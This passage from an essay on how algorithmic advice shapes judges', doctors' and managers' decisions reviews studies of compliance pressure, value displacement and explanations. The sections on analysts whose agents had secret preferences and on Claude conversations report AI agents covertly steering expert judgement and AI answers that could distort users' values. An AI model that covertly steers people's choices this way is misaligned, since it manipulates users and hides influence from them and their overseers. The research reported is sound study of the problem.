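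### Why people comply against their own judgement

The physicians seem to have believed the labels. Other people follow advice they doubt because departing from it could hurt them. McLaughlin and Spiess call this recommendation-dependent preferences. The recommendation becomes a default, and a mistake hurts decision-makers more if they departed from it than if they followed it, as with the judge who fears an audit.

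The same pressure can also work in favour of release. Let E be the extra cost to the judge of detaining a harmless defendant whom the tool recommended releasing. With D and H still standing for the costs of a wrongful detention and a wrongful release, her threshold for detention becomes:

(D + E) / (D + E + H)

If all three costs are equal, the threshold is 2/3, whereas the audit penalty lowered it to 1/3. So a judge who faces both penalties will follow the recommendation for any defendant whose risk she puts between 1/3 and 2/3. What she learned at the hearing affects the outcome only if it moves her estimate outside that range.

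McLaughlin and Spiess also point to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, as a source of pressure to follow recommendations. If people compare their results with what the recommended action would have brought, doing worse will hurt more than doing better will please them, so the pressure could persist even where nobody audits their decisions.

If people fear to reject a particular recommendation, one remedy is for the tool to give it less often. Another is for the tool to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Suppose the judge puts a borderline defendant's risk at 40%. If the tool recommends detention, her threshold for jailing him is 1/3, so she jails him. If the tool gives no recommendation and her estimate stays at 40%, her threshold returns to 1/2, which reflects her own values, and she releases him.

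Withholding an uncertain score deprives the decision-maker of some information, but McLaughlin and Spiess show that doing so can still improve decisions when the score would add little and the pressure to comply is strong. If a system normally gives only two recommendations, adding "don't know" as a third can even be informative, since the judge learns from it that the risk is somewhere in the middle.

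A change in Kentucky's bail system let researchers see whether recommendations have this kind of influence outside a model. Judges there already received a prediction of low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation against requiring low- and moderate-risk defendants to post money bail to leave jail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reasoned that if recommendations affect judges only by informing them, adding one to a prediction they already had should not change their decisions.

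Decisions to release without money bail rose by 50% in the low and moderate groups. Some of that increase may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributes a 30–40% increase in borderline cases to the recommendation alone. She also looked at people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose risk level would already have been obvious to judges. Releases without money bail also rose in that group, by about 15 percentage points.

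Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the state's advice can share the blame for what follows with whoever wrote the recommendation. In the formula, this lowers H, the harm to the judge from a bad release. If D and H were equal, halving H raises the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3, just as the extra harm from rejecting a release recommendation did. Release figures alone therefore cannot show whether the judges felt protected when they followed the advice or exposed when they didn't.

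*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that about 90% of cases just before the law had low or moderate scores, yet judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of those. If the judges had been acting on a considered view of the risk, a recommendation that gave them no new information should not have changed their decisions so much. Many of the earlier harsh decisions may have been made for self-protection, rather than because of prediction errors or to serve a public aim.

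Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders may have given judges similar cover. It could recommend only longer sentences, and only for people with high scores, yet sentences for sex offenders as a whole fell after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political attack if they were lenient and the offender committed another crime. Several judges had told them in interviews that wrongly releasing someone has worse consequences for a judge than detaining someone unnecessarily. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and judges may simply have concluded from the scores that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

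### What juries do to doctors who disagree

Doctors have to think about lawsuits. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the case did not mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share fell to 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

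These figures suggest that agreeing with the AI is safer for a radiologist worried about being sued. Jurors found against the radiologist far less often when the AI had also missed the bleed than when the radiologist alone had missed it, although the patient suffered the same harm. The difference is the extra penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, here imposed by jurors. Telling jurors about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When both had missed the bleed and jurors learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient.

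The order in which a radiologist looks at the scan and the AI's output also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2026) describes a second mock-jury experiment by the same lead researcher, with 282 participants. In the case they read, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving a drug that can worsen a bleed. Some jurors read that the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Others read that the radiologist interpreted it first without the AI and then again with it.

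In the single-reading version, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-reading version. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the double-reading share is close to the share when no AI was involved. A record of independent judgement seems to remove much of the penalty for disagreeing, even when the disagreement is a mistake.

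People answered these short written cases individually, while real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together, so the percentages should not be read as forecasts of verdicts. The scenarios also did not include a radiologist who accepts a false alarm and sends a healthy patient for a risky procedure. If jurors were lenient about that mistake as well, doctors would have even more reason to follow an AI they doubted.

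### How people can rely too much and too little

Judges' response to Kentucky's reform looks large or small depending on the outcome measured and the comparison used. Albright found a large response to the state's recommendations. But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reports that release among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63% to 67%, when full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Albright measured the use of money bail, which differs from release because some defendants pay bail and go home. Albright also compared judges' decisions with their earlier practice, while the society compared them with full compliance.

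In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell sharply at the score where the tool's advice switched from "release" to "detain", even though judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. Recommendations can strongly affect borderline cases even when judges override many of them elsewhere, so these judges could have given the advice too much weight in some cases and too little in others.

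How decision-makers respond may depend largely on what else they have to go on. Virginia's judges had a professional tradition for treating young defendants, and they largely kept to it. The physicians in the sensitivity experiments had only an invented disease and a label. *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study, found that physicians who could no longer follow a system's rationale often went back to their own assessment, which they could do only because they had one. This explanation fits the findings, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Having a view of one's own also doesn't guarantee a good override, as most of the mid-Atlantic judges showed.

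An override rate is therefore a poor measure of how well people use advice. Fewer overrides would probably have improved predictions in the mid-Atlantic city. In Virginia, they would have sent more young people to prison, and in the first sensitivity experiment they would have left more patients without a treatment that worked. A court or hospital that wants to know whether its staff rely too much on a tool has to look at which recommendations they reject, why, and what happens to the people affected.

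## Can advice replace a decision-maker's values without being noticed?

Karlan imagines a hiring manager called Hallie, who receives more than 250 applications for an entry-level job and has time to interview about half a dozen people. She wants to hire someone qualified and is committed to treating every applicant fairly. A résumé filter that looks for signs of success in education and earlier jobs gives her a shortlist of 15. She interviews six of them, and the person she hires does the job well.

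Hallie would say that she kept both commitments, but Karlan thinks she probably broke the second. In audit studies of hiring, identical résumés get more callbacks when they carry male, white-sounding names, and he sees no sign that filtering software has ended this. If the filter dropped qualified people because it associated some feature of their résumés with poor performance, the search was unfair, no matter how good the person she hired was. Karlan argues from general research on hiring and does not test a particular product. He also concedes that what fairness in hiring requires is a complicated question.

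In a second version of the story, Hallie has doubts about the filter. She cannot question it, and its supplier tells her that its workings are a business secret. She is short of time, so she uses it anyway. In a third version, a human assistant does the initial screening. Hallie notices that the chosen applicants have white-sounding names and degrees from elite private colleges, and she asks why. The assistant wanted the "right kind of people". Hallie is appalled and refuses to use the list.

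For Karlan, the difference is that people can give reasons when asked and be held to account. He may overrate the human assistant. A more guarded one could have given a respectable answer, and a language model will now answer Hallie's question too, though perhaps with reasons that had nothing to do with its choice. Hallie also noticed the pattern in the assistant's list before she asked about it, and she could look for the same pattern in the software's 15 names even if nobody would explain it to her.

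Karlan names four conditions that together make such decisions likely: the decision is complex, the person relies moderately on the algorithm, the algorithm is opaque, and the person knows little about how such systems behave. Complexity matters because it pushes people to rely on the algorithm. Reliance has to be moderate because someone who relies on the algorithm almost entirely, such as a supervisor of trading software that acts too fast for anyone to intervene, hardly makes a decision at all. Knowing how such systems behave can make up for some of the opacity. If Hallie had heard that résumé filters score poorly in fairness audits, she could have been more suspicious of her shortlist without learning how the filter worked.

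In a fourth version of the case, Hallie does not care about fairness and wants only a competent hire. When her assistant talks about the "right kind of people", she agrees. Her decision is authentic because it matches her values, but Karlan sees nothing good in that match. He also accepts that other considerations can outweigh authenticity. If software steers a car away from a pedestrian, saving the pedestrian's life matters more than whether the manoeuvre expressed the driver's values.

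In the versions where Hallie cares about fairness, she still cares about it even when her decision goes against it. Value displacement goes further, because advice shifts decision-makers from their own priorities to those built into the advice, without their choosing it. Suppose the first Hallie works with the filter for five years and gradually comes to think of a good applicant as someone with the features it selects for. She has become much like the fourth Hallie. Authenticity depends on the ideals a person accepts at the time, so her decisions now count as authentic again. Someone could detect the change only with a record of what she valued before the software arrived, such as a stated commitment.

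### How priorities can shift

A bail judge's screen shows each defendant's probability of harm but not the job he might lose in jail. After a few hundred cases, she may come to treat risk as the main question, although nobody has given her a reason to care less about wrongful detention. In an experiment with lay participants, Green and Chen (2021) found that seeing risk scores changed both how much risk people thought there was and how they weighed it against other aims.

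In the threshold formula, that changes not only p but also D and H, which measure how bad each mistake is. If the bail judge came to see a wrongful release as twice as bad as a wrongful detention, she would jail the defendant with a 35% risk, just as a judge who fears an audit would. But she would think she was doing the right thing, whereas the judge who fears an audit knows she is acting against her own view.

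A recommendation can also become a default that changes the question a judge asks. Suppose she has promised to release young defendants unless the danger is clear. When the tool recommends detention, she may instead ask whether there is a good reason to reject its advice. If 20 of 100 young defendants are clearly dangerous, 50 clearly are not, and the evidence about the other 30 is mixed, a judge who applies the promise detains 20. If the tool recommends detaining the 30 unclear cases as well, and she rejects its advice only when she finds a strong reason, she detains 50. She may read every file carefully and still not notice that she has broken her promise.

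When advice comes with reasons, a decision-maker can adopt the reasons as well as the recommendation. The judge has to explain her rulings, and a language-model assistant gives her explanations she can use as written. If she writes that a defendant shows "an escalating pattern" because the assistant put it that way, the phrase becomes part of her record, and she may look for escalation in the next file. She could come to treat escalation as her own test of danger without ever deciding that it was a good one.

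People can also pick up an adviser's pattern of judgement without hearing any arguments. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, recruited 1,096 people online to predict how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release. Each participant judged 50 defendants, making a first prediction for each one alone. Some then saw an algorithm's prediction for that defendant and could revise their own, with the frequency varying by group.

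| When people saw the algorithm's prediction | Gap between their first predictions and the algorithm's | First predictions at least as accurate as the algorithm's | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.92 | 52.5% | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always | 0.32 | 58.0% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| At random times | 0.52 | 56.8% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When a trained policy expected it to help | 0.47 | 62.5% | 22.9% | 51.4% |

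The gap is a statistical measure (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of how differently two sets of numbers are spread, with zero meaning the spreads are identical. People who always saw the algorithm's prediction had the smallest gap, even though they made their first prediction about each defendant before seeing the algorithm's. They seem to have come to imitate the algorithm during the experiment.

Part of this was probably learning, since their first predictions matched or beat the algorithm's more often than those of people who received no advice. But closer resemblance did not mean greater accuracy, since people who saw advice only when it was likely to help resembled the algorithm less and matched or beat it more often. The measure also compares only the overall spread of predictions, so people could close the gap just by noticing which figures the algorithm tends to use, without agreeing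 with it about any particular defendant.

An auditor who counted only revisions could easily miss this influence. People who received advice at random times accepted it 68% of the time, compared with only about 30% for those who always received it. But constant advice may already have shaped the predictions that this second group made alone.

The two types of error bear more directly on values. All the advised groups raised fewer false alarms than the group without advice, but they missed more of the defendants who went on to break the terms of their release. In a court, that would mean fewer wrongful detentions and more wrongful releases, and nobody had asked the participants which they minded more. A change in how participants estimated risk could produce the same result, so this does not show that their values changed. Even so, advice that contains only predictions can change who is harmed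 by mistakes.

The slowest mechanism is disuse. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of moral deskilling, the decline of moral skills that people stop practising, and Karlan extends the worry from skills to values. He asks whether someone who knows nothing about a kind of situation except that she runs an algorithm to settle it still has any values there, or values only the algorithm. He also considers whether the person and the algorithm might together form the system that does the valuing, so that she takes on more of the algorithm's values the more she relies on it. He offers these as extreme possibilities and has no data on how often they occur. It is easier to imagine a milder version, in which the bail judge, after several years of following the tool, can still recite her promise but no longer has much idea of what a clear danger looks like.

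### Analysts whose agents had secret preferences

The most direct experiment on this question comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether an AI agent with a hidden preference could steer experts' judgement. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 61 analysts with experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) took part. Fifty used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

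The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether its advisory programme worked and whether to expand it. To do this, they had to decide how to measure productivity, which comparison method to use, whether to estimate the effect for all farms or only enrolled ones, and how to weight the data. Each question had two defensible answers. The researchers randomly picked one for each agent to favour and did not tell the analysts. The agents had to argue for that answer without misrepresenting the data, and to change position if the evidence contradicted it.

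Some of these technical-looking questions involve values. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives the example of analysts who could measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. A cooperative might prefer the first measure if its members are short of land and the second if they are short of money. Choosing a measure partly determines what counts as success, as it did when a hospital algorithm predicted costs instead of illness.

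On average, the analysts chose the answer their agent favoured 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports rates of 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for the scope. Because each agent's favoured answer was random, an agent with no influence would have matched its analyst's choice about half the time, even if every analyst had already preferred the same answer. If equal numbers of agents favoured each answer, 86% agreement means that analysts whose agents argued for an answer chose it 72 percentage points more often than the other analysts did.

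Some of the expert analysts had stated a preference before their agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other answer and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The 6% rate gives some idea of how often people change their minds during such work anyway, although the agent's agreement may have kept some of them from reconsidering. The difference is large even allowing for this.

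When the analysts later explained their choices, 77% used their agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% said explicitly that the arguments came from the AI. They may not have been hiding anything, since people often absorb a point and forget who made it, and an analyst asked to justify a method may see no reason to name the source of the justification. But a supervisor reading these explanations would have taken most of them for independent reasoning.

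Self-reports didn't reveal the influence either. Mediafax reports that 52% of those who answered the final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agents had influenced these people about as much as they had influenced those who said the AI had taken the lead. Analysts who had followed their agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as the others.

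The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it did not. If the two groups were about the same size, that is a difference of four or five people. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives p-values for the effect on the overall recommendation, which included the option of prolonging the programme. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. The p-value was 0.037 in the unadjusted analysis and 0.069 in the main one, which adjusted for the participants' characteristics. Both tests were one-tailed, so they covered only an effect in the expected direction. Allowing for an effect in either direction would roughly double both figures, so it is uncertain from this trial whether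 the agents changed the final advice at all.

According to Obozrevatel, the researchers' explanation is that by this stage the analysts had a numerical estimate and a fixed standard to compare it with, a 3–4% rise in productivity. If that is right, setting the standard in advance gave some protection, much as the judge's promise might if she had put a number on it. But it protected only the last step. The analysts' earlier choices affected the estimate itself, so an agent that influenced those choices could help push the estimate past the standard without saying anything about what the standard should be.

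The agents may also have improved the work. Three of the 50 analysts who used an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without one. Those who used an agent also took less time, with a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. The researchers warn against attributing these differences to the AI, because the analysts chose whether to use it and those who declined had less experience on average. Still, analysts can adopt an agent's priorities and do good work, so a manager who checked only for speed and errors would have had no reason to worry about these agents.

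The 86% figure is probably higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their influence. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* also notes that the trial covered only one task. But random assignment meant that the agents pushed different analysts in different directions, whereas a commercial model may have the same leaning for every user. Even a weak leaning could then move a whole profession the same way, and colleagues who compared their conclusions might not notice its influence because they would agree.

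The analysts had made no promises to anyone, so the trial does not show how firmly people hold to a public commitment. The Virginia judges' leniency towards the young largely survived the state's risk tool, but that leniency long predated the tool. Many of the analysts, by contrast, were forming their views as they worked, while the agent was already presenting its arguments.

### When people ask to be told what matters

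The agents in the trial had an undisclosed preference, which most people who ask an AI for advice don't encounter. A second study by Anthropic, *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), examined ordinary use. It covered about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. After filtering out purely technical exchanges, the researchers had another Claude model rate each conversation on whether it could lead the user towards false beliefs, distorted value judgements, or actions at odds with the user's values. They checked its ratings against human ones.

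In this study, a value judgement is distorted if it has shifted away from what the person actually values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job, who cares most about creative fulfilment but starts giving more weight to titles or pay after talking to Claude. The model rated the potential for such a distortion as severe in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations, which would be about 700 in a sample of this size. It rated the potential as moderate in about 1 in 210 and mild in about 1 in 70.

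In typical cases, Claude labelled someone's behaviour "toxic" or "manipulative", or told users definitively what to put first in their relationships. The users had usually asked for this, with questions such as "what should I do?", and they accepted the answers with little resistance. Anthropic concludes that users were asking Claude to judge for them, and that Claude was not pushing them in a direction of its own. Claude gave its judgement when it could have turned the question back to them.

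The study also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, but below average when the text suggested that someone had acted on a distorted value judgement. Some people who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them later wrote that "it wasn't me". Users who leave ratings may not be typical, but the pattern suggests that satisfaction at the time does not reliably show whether advice has respected a person's values.

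These figures count conversations that could distort someone's values, not confirmed cases. The rating model was given a snapshot of each exchange, which seldom shows what the user cared about a month earlier. The data also came from consumers, not from judges or doctors at work. The combined rate for all three kinds of distortion was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 9.5%, compared with about 5.6% for healthcare and wellness and 3% for legal and government matters. Professionals may face less of this risk because they are less personally involved in the decisions they make at work, but nobody has yet run the same analysis on professional use.

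### Telling displacement from learning

Changing one's mind after taking advice is often good. If an assistant showed the bail judge sound evidence that most young people in her county return to the same jobs and families after a short stay in jail, she might reasonably detain more of them. TecnoAndroid makes this objection to the alarming reading of the analysts' trial, arguing that all the options were defensible and that following a convincing, methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual independence.

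That is true of any single analyst. One who hears a good case for yield per hectare and adopts it has done nothing foolish. But the better answer was the same for everyone in the group, so if the agents' arguments had helped people find it, analysts with opposing agents should have ended up closer together. They ended up far apart, each on the side randomly assigned to their agent, so learning which answer was better cannot explain the result.

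It is still possible that neither answer was better. Each analyst may then have learned something true about one option and lost nothing by choosing it, and the agent simply settled a choice that had to be made somehow. But the choices affected how effective the programme appeared to be, and the cooperative would presumably want to know that its estimate depended on a nearly arbitrary choice. An analyst who recognised the tie could have reported both results. Most of those who adopted their agent's case for one side without mentioning its source were poorly placed to notice the tie.

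This suggests testing, in other settings, whether the decision-maker would have ended up on the opposite side if the adviser had argued for it equally well. If so, the outcome depended on who happened to advise her. If she would have rejected the opposite case, the content of the argument probably made the difference, and she has learned from it. Nobody can run this test on one person and one decision, because she can't unhear the first argument before hearing the second. An organisation can run it on a group, as Anthropic's researchers did, by randomly assigning similar people to hear opposite cases. It can also approximate the test with an individual by showing her the best case for each side before she decides.

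The test has a weakness when the advice is a score instead of an argument. Moving towards an accurate score is often sensible whatever a person's values, but it does not always improve their prediction. In data from an earlier bail experiment that Noti and Chen re-examined, people's first predictions were strictly more accurate than the algorithm's 36% of the time. In about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's figure made their predictions worse. Known outcomes can expose such mistakes, but they cannot show that a judge now cares too little about wrongful detention, so the evidence for displacement has to come from how she treats defendants whose risk she estimates to be the same. If she used to release young defendants whose risk she put at 35% and now detains them, and nothing she has learned explains the difference, she is probably weighing her values differently.

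Karlan's account has difficulty with a separate issue, whether the adviser meant to influence the decision-maker. He describes a graduate student, Georgia, who searches the web before choosing between philosophy and law school. In one version, a group of law schools has paid the search company to favour articles that recommend law. In the other, the search engine works normally and happens to show her the same articles. Everything she reads is accurate in both versions. Karlan thinks the paid-for results make her decision inauthentic, because she was committed to reading a representative range of views, but he does not want to say the same about an ordinary search.

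His four conditions cannot explain this difference, because the search engine's opacity, Georgia's limited knowledge of it, her reliance on it and the complexity of her choice are the same in both versions. He notes that a rival theory, which ties authenticity to a person's life goals, may find no deep difference between the versions. That theory seems closer to the truth on the narrower question of whether she kept her commitment, because she set out to read a range of views and did not get one in either version. She can blame the law schools for paying, but their payment does not change what she read. Similarly, the analysts' choices followed their agents' even though nobody at Anthropic wanted any particular analyst to favour yield per hectare.

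Another useful sign is whether the decision-maker is open about the change. Suppose two judges made the same promise about defendants under 21, and both now detain them at a 35% risk. One withdraws the promise, saying that she has read new evidence about what happens to young people after release and explaining why it persuaded her. The other tells voters that she still detains the young only when the danger is clear. The first judge's evidence may be one-sided, but other people can examine it and argue with her. They can't do this with the second judge because she hasn't disclosed any change. She may be sincere, since her idea of what "clear" means has changed.

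She could protect herself by writing down, before the tool arrives, how she would decide a dozen typical cases and why. A year later she could decide them again without looking at her earlier answers. Comparing the two sets would show her whether her decisions had changed. If they had, she would still have to work out whether she had learned something.

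## Do explanations help people tell sound advice from unsound advice?

The bail judge still can't tell whether the 19-year-old's score is high because of his age. The county could add an explanation to her screen, meant to answer that kind of question. There are several types of explanation, and she would learn something different from each.

### What explanations show and leave out

A list of feature weights shows how much each fact about a defendant raised or lowered his score. SHAP, a widely used method for producing such a list, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* describes SHAP as averaging the difference a fact makes across all possible combinations of the other facts.

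Suppose a simplified bail tool uses only a defendant's age and whether they have an earlier arrest. It puts the risk at 10% for an older defendant with no earlier arrest, 19% for a young one with no earlier arrest, 14% for an older one with an arrest, and 35% for a young one with an arrest. Youth adds 9 points without an arrest and 21 with one, so its weight is the average, 15. An arrest adds 4 points for an older defendant and 16 for a young one, so its weight is 10. Together the weights account for the 25-point difference between a young defendant with an arrest and an older one without.

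The judge would learn from the weights that his age counted for more than his arrest, but she wouldn't learn that 12 of the 25 points arise only when the two facts occur together. She also couldn't tell whether young people with an arrest commit more violence or merely get arrested more often.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to different advice. With the county's threshold at 20%, the simplified tool would have recommended release if the defendant had been older (14%) or if he had never been arrested before (19%). Both explanations are true, but if the screen showed only the second, the judge would probably conclude that the prior arrest had determined the advice, and would miss the conflict with her promise.

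Heat maps highlight the parts of an image, or the words in a text, that most influenced a model's output. They don't show what the model detected in those parts. A bright patch over one lung could mean that the model detected an infection there, or that it responded to a tube lying across the patient's chest.

A language model's written reasoning can cover anything, including how facts combine, and people can read it without training. But it may leave out what produced the advice.

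Feature weights and counterfactuals can both miss unequal treatment that works through proxies, which matters to decision-makers committed to fairness. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) describes an experiment in which people read about refused credit applications, with explanations in the form of a points table, SHAP-style values or a counterfactual. The paper notes that none of these can detect unequal treatment of men and women if sex is not an input to the model, even when other inputs stand in for it. Likewise, if the bail tool inferred youth from the date of a first arrest, its list of weights would show the date but not that it stood in for age.

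### A good explanation for bad advice

In a hypothetical case, a hospital doctor sees a 78-year-old man who is struggling to breathe. An AI system recommends treating him for heart failure. Its explanation lists an apparently enlarged heart on the X-ray, swollen ankles and years of high blood pressure. These findings are true and suggest heart failure, but he has pneumonia. The system recommended the treatment because most of the frail, elderly patients in its training data had heart failure, and it would have given the same advice if his ankles had been normal. The doctor finds no error in the explanation and gives him a drug for heart failure.

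A decision-maker learns little from a plausible explanation if the system explains its wrong advice almost as plausibly as its right advice. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time, and gives a plausible explanation with 90% of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. A plausible explanation should then raise her confidence only from 80% to 82%, and an implausible one should lower it to 67%. As explanations for wrong advice become more convincing, a convincing explanation becomes weaker evidence that the advice is right.

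### More acceptance of right and wrong advice alike

In early studies where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*). In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the help of the AI and its explanations. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better still by copying its every answer.

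Bansal and colleagues ran experiments in which 1,626 people worked with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw highlighted words or a written argument as an explanation.

People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone in every condition, but explanations did not help significantly more than the confidence figure. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

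In a pilot with beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for both verdicts misled people less than highlighting only the evidence for the AI's choice. The researchers then tried an adaptive version that showed the evidence for both verdicts only when the AI's confidence was low, but people's decisions were not significantly better than with the other kinds of explanation.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians on patients much like the man in the invented case. According to Physician's Weekly, the clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with those of a systematically biased model.

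Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used the standard model with explanations. It fell 11.3 points when they used the biased model without explanations. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (pslhub, 2023) reports that explanations did not mitigate this harm. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report a drop of 9.1 points with explanations, so most of the harm remained.

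According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations explicitly highlighted that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still followed the advice. Perhaps they did not understand what the highlighting meant, or assumed that the model had detected something in the bones that they could not see.

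Explanations also seem to add little when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The last gain was not statistically significant. The surgeons also went through the conditions in that order, so even if that gain was real, it could have come from seeing the scans again.

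### The newest trials

In some recent results, explanations improve decisions overall but don't clearly help people reject wrong advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the odds of a correct decision were about 16% higher when the AI's advice came with a written explanation. That would raise accuracy from 60%, for example, to about 63.5%. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

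Explanations can raise overall accuracy even if nobody gets better at spotting errors. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and explanations persuade doctors to accept an extra 5% of its recommendations, right and wrong alike. The doctors gain four correct decisions and lose one. Their hospital would welcome the net gain of three, but the doctors would catch one fewer of the AI's mistakes.

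In the largest of the recent tests on a real task, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals for improving health care (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*). Some worked alone, some received recommendations from GPT-4 (an OpenAI model long since surpassed), and some also received its written reasons. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and the proposals were real entries to a global competition run by MIT Solve.

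Written explanations had the most influence on subjective criteria, where evaluators had the least to check. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that evaluators followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones on subjective criteria, with no significant difference on objective criteria. Mouse-tracking data also suggested that evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's objective reasons for rejecting a proposal overrode the AI more often, especially when they had its written explanation.

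A later account of the same research, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is less favourable to explanations. It reports that recommendations improved evaluators' decisions when given without explanations but not when given with written reasons, even though evaluators followed the explained ones more. The reasons made evaluators particularly likely to accept advice to reject a proposal, including proposals that an independent expert panel had wanted to advance. The study used the panel's judgment to decide which rejections were wrong, so it can't show how many of the rejected proposals would have worked.

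In some fields, experience may help people resist unsound advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations increased automation bias among lay participants, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. But in the earlier version of the innovation study, the effects were similar for experts and non-experts. This may be because physicians could compare the advice with their own diagnosis, whereas even an expert judging whether an early idea is promising has little to check an argument against.

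### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations usually fail because they describe how the AI reached its answer instead of helping a person check whether the answer is correct. In the paper's example, an AI reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI highlights the path, she can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it runs through a wall. She then has to solve only the mazes where the AI's path fails, so the two together can outperform either alone, even if the AI is the weaker solver.

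Many problems in computer science are slow to solve but quick to check once someone proposes a solution. However, a failed check does not always show that the AI's answer is wrong. If the AI says a maze can be solved and gives an invalid path, its explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way through.

Fok and Weld classified 29 tests from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five tests, and all five showed that explanations had helped people and AI together do better than either alone, while none of the other 24 did. This pattern depends on the two researchers' own classifications, and the five successful tests involved mazes or questions with a definite answer. Human-AI teams may do well on such tasks for other reasons too.

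The bail judge can check the facts an explanation mentions, such as an arrest or an address. But no explanation could let her verify, in this sense, that a defendant will hurt someone next month, because the prediction is about the future. Fok and Weld accept that most decisions are like this, which limits what they expect from any explanation.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the claim that an explanation must be verifiable to be useful. They start with an ideal reasoner who has the whole case file and knows how every fact in it relates to the outcome. A system computes its explanation from the file and its own prediction, so this reasoner cannot learn anything new from the explanation. Explanations can therefore be valuable only because real people overlook or misread information in the file.

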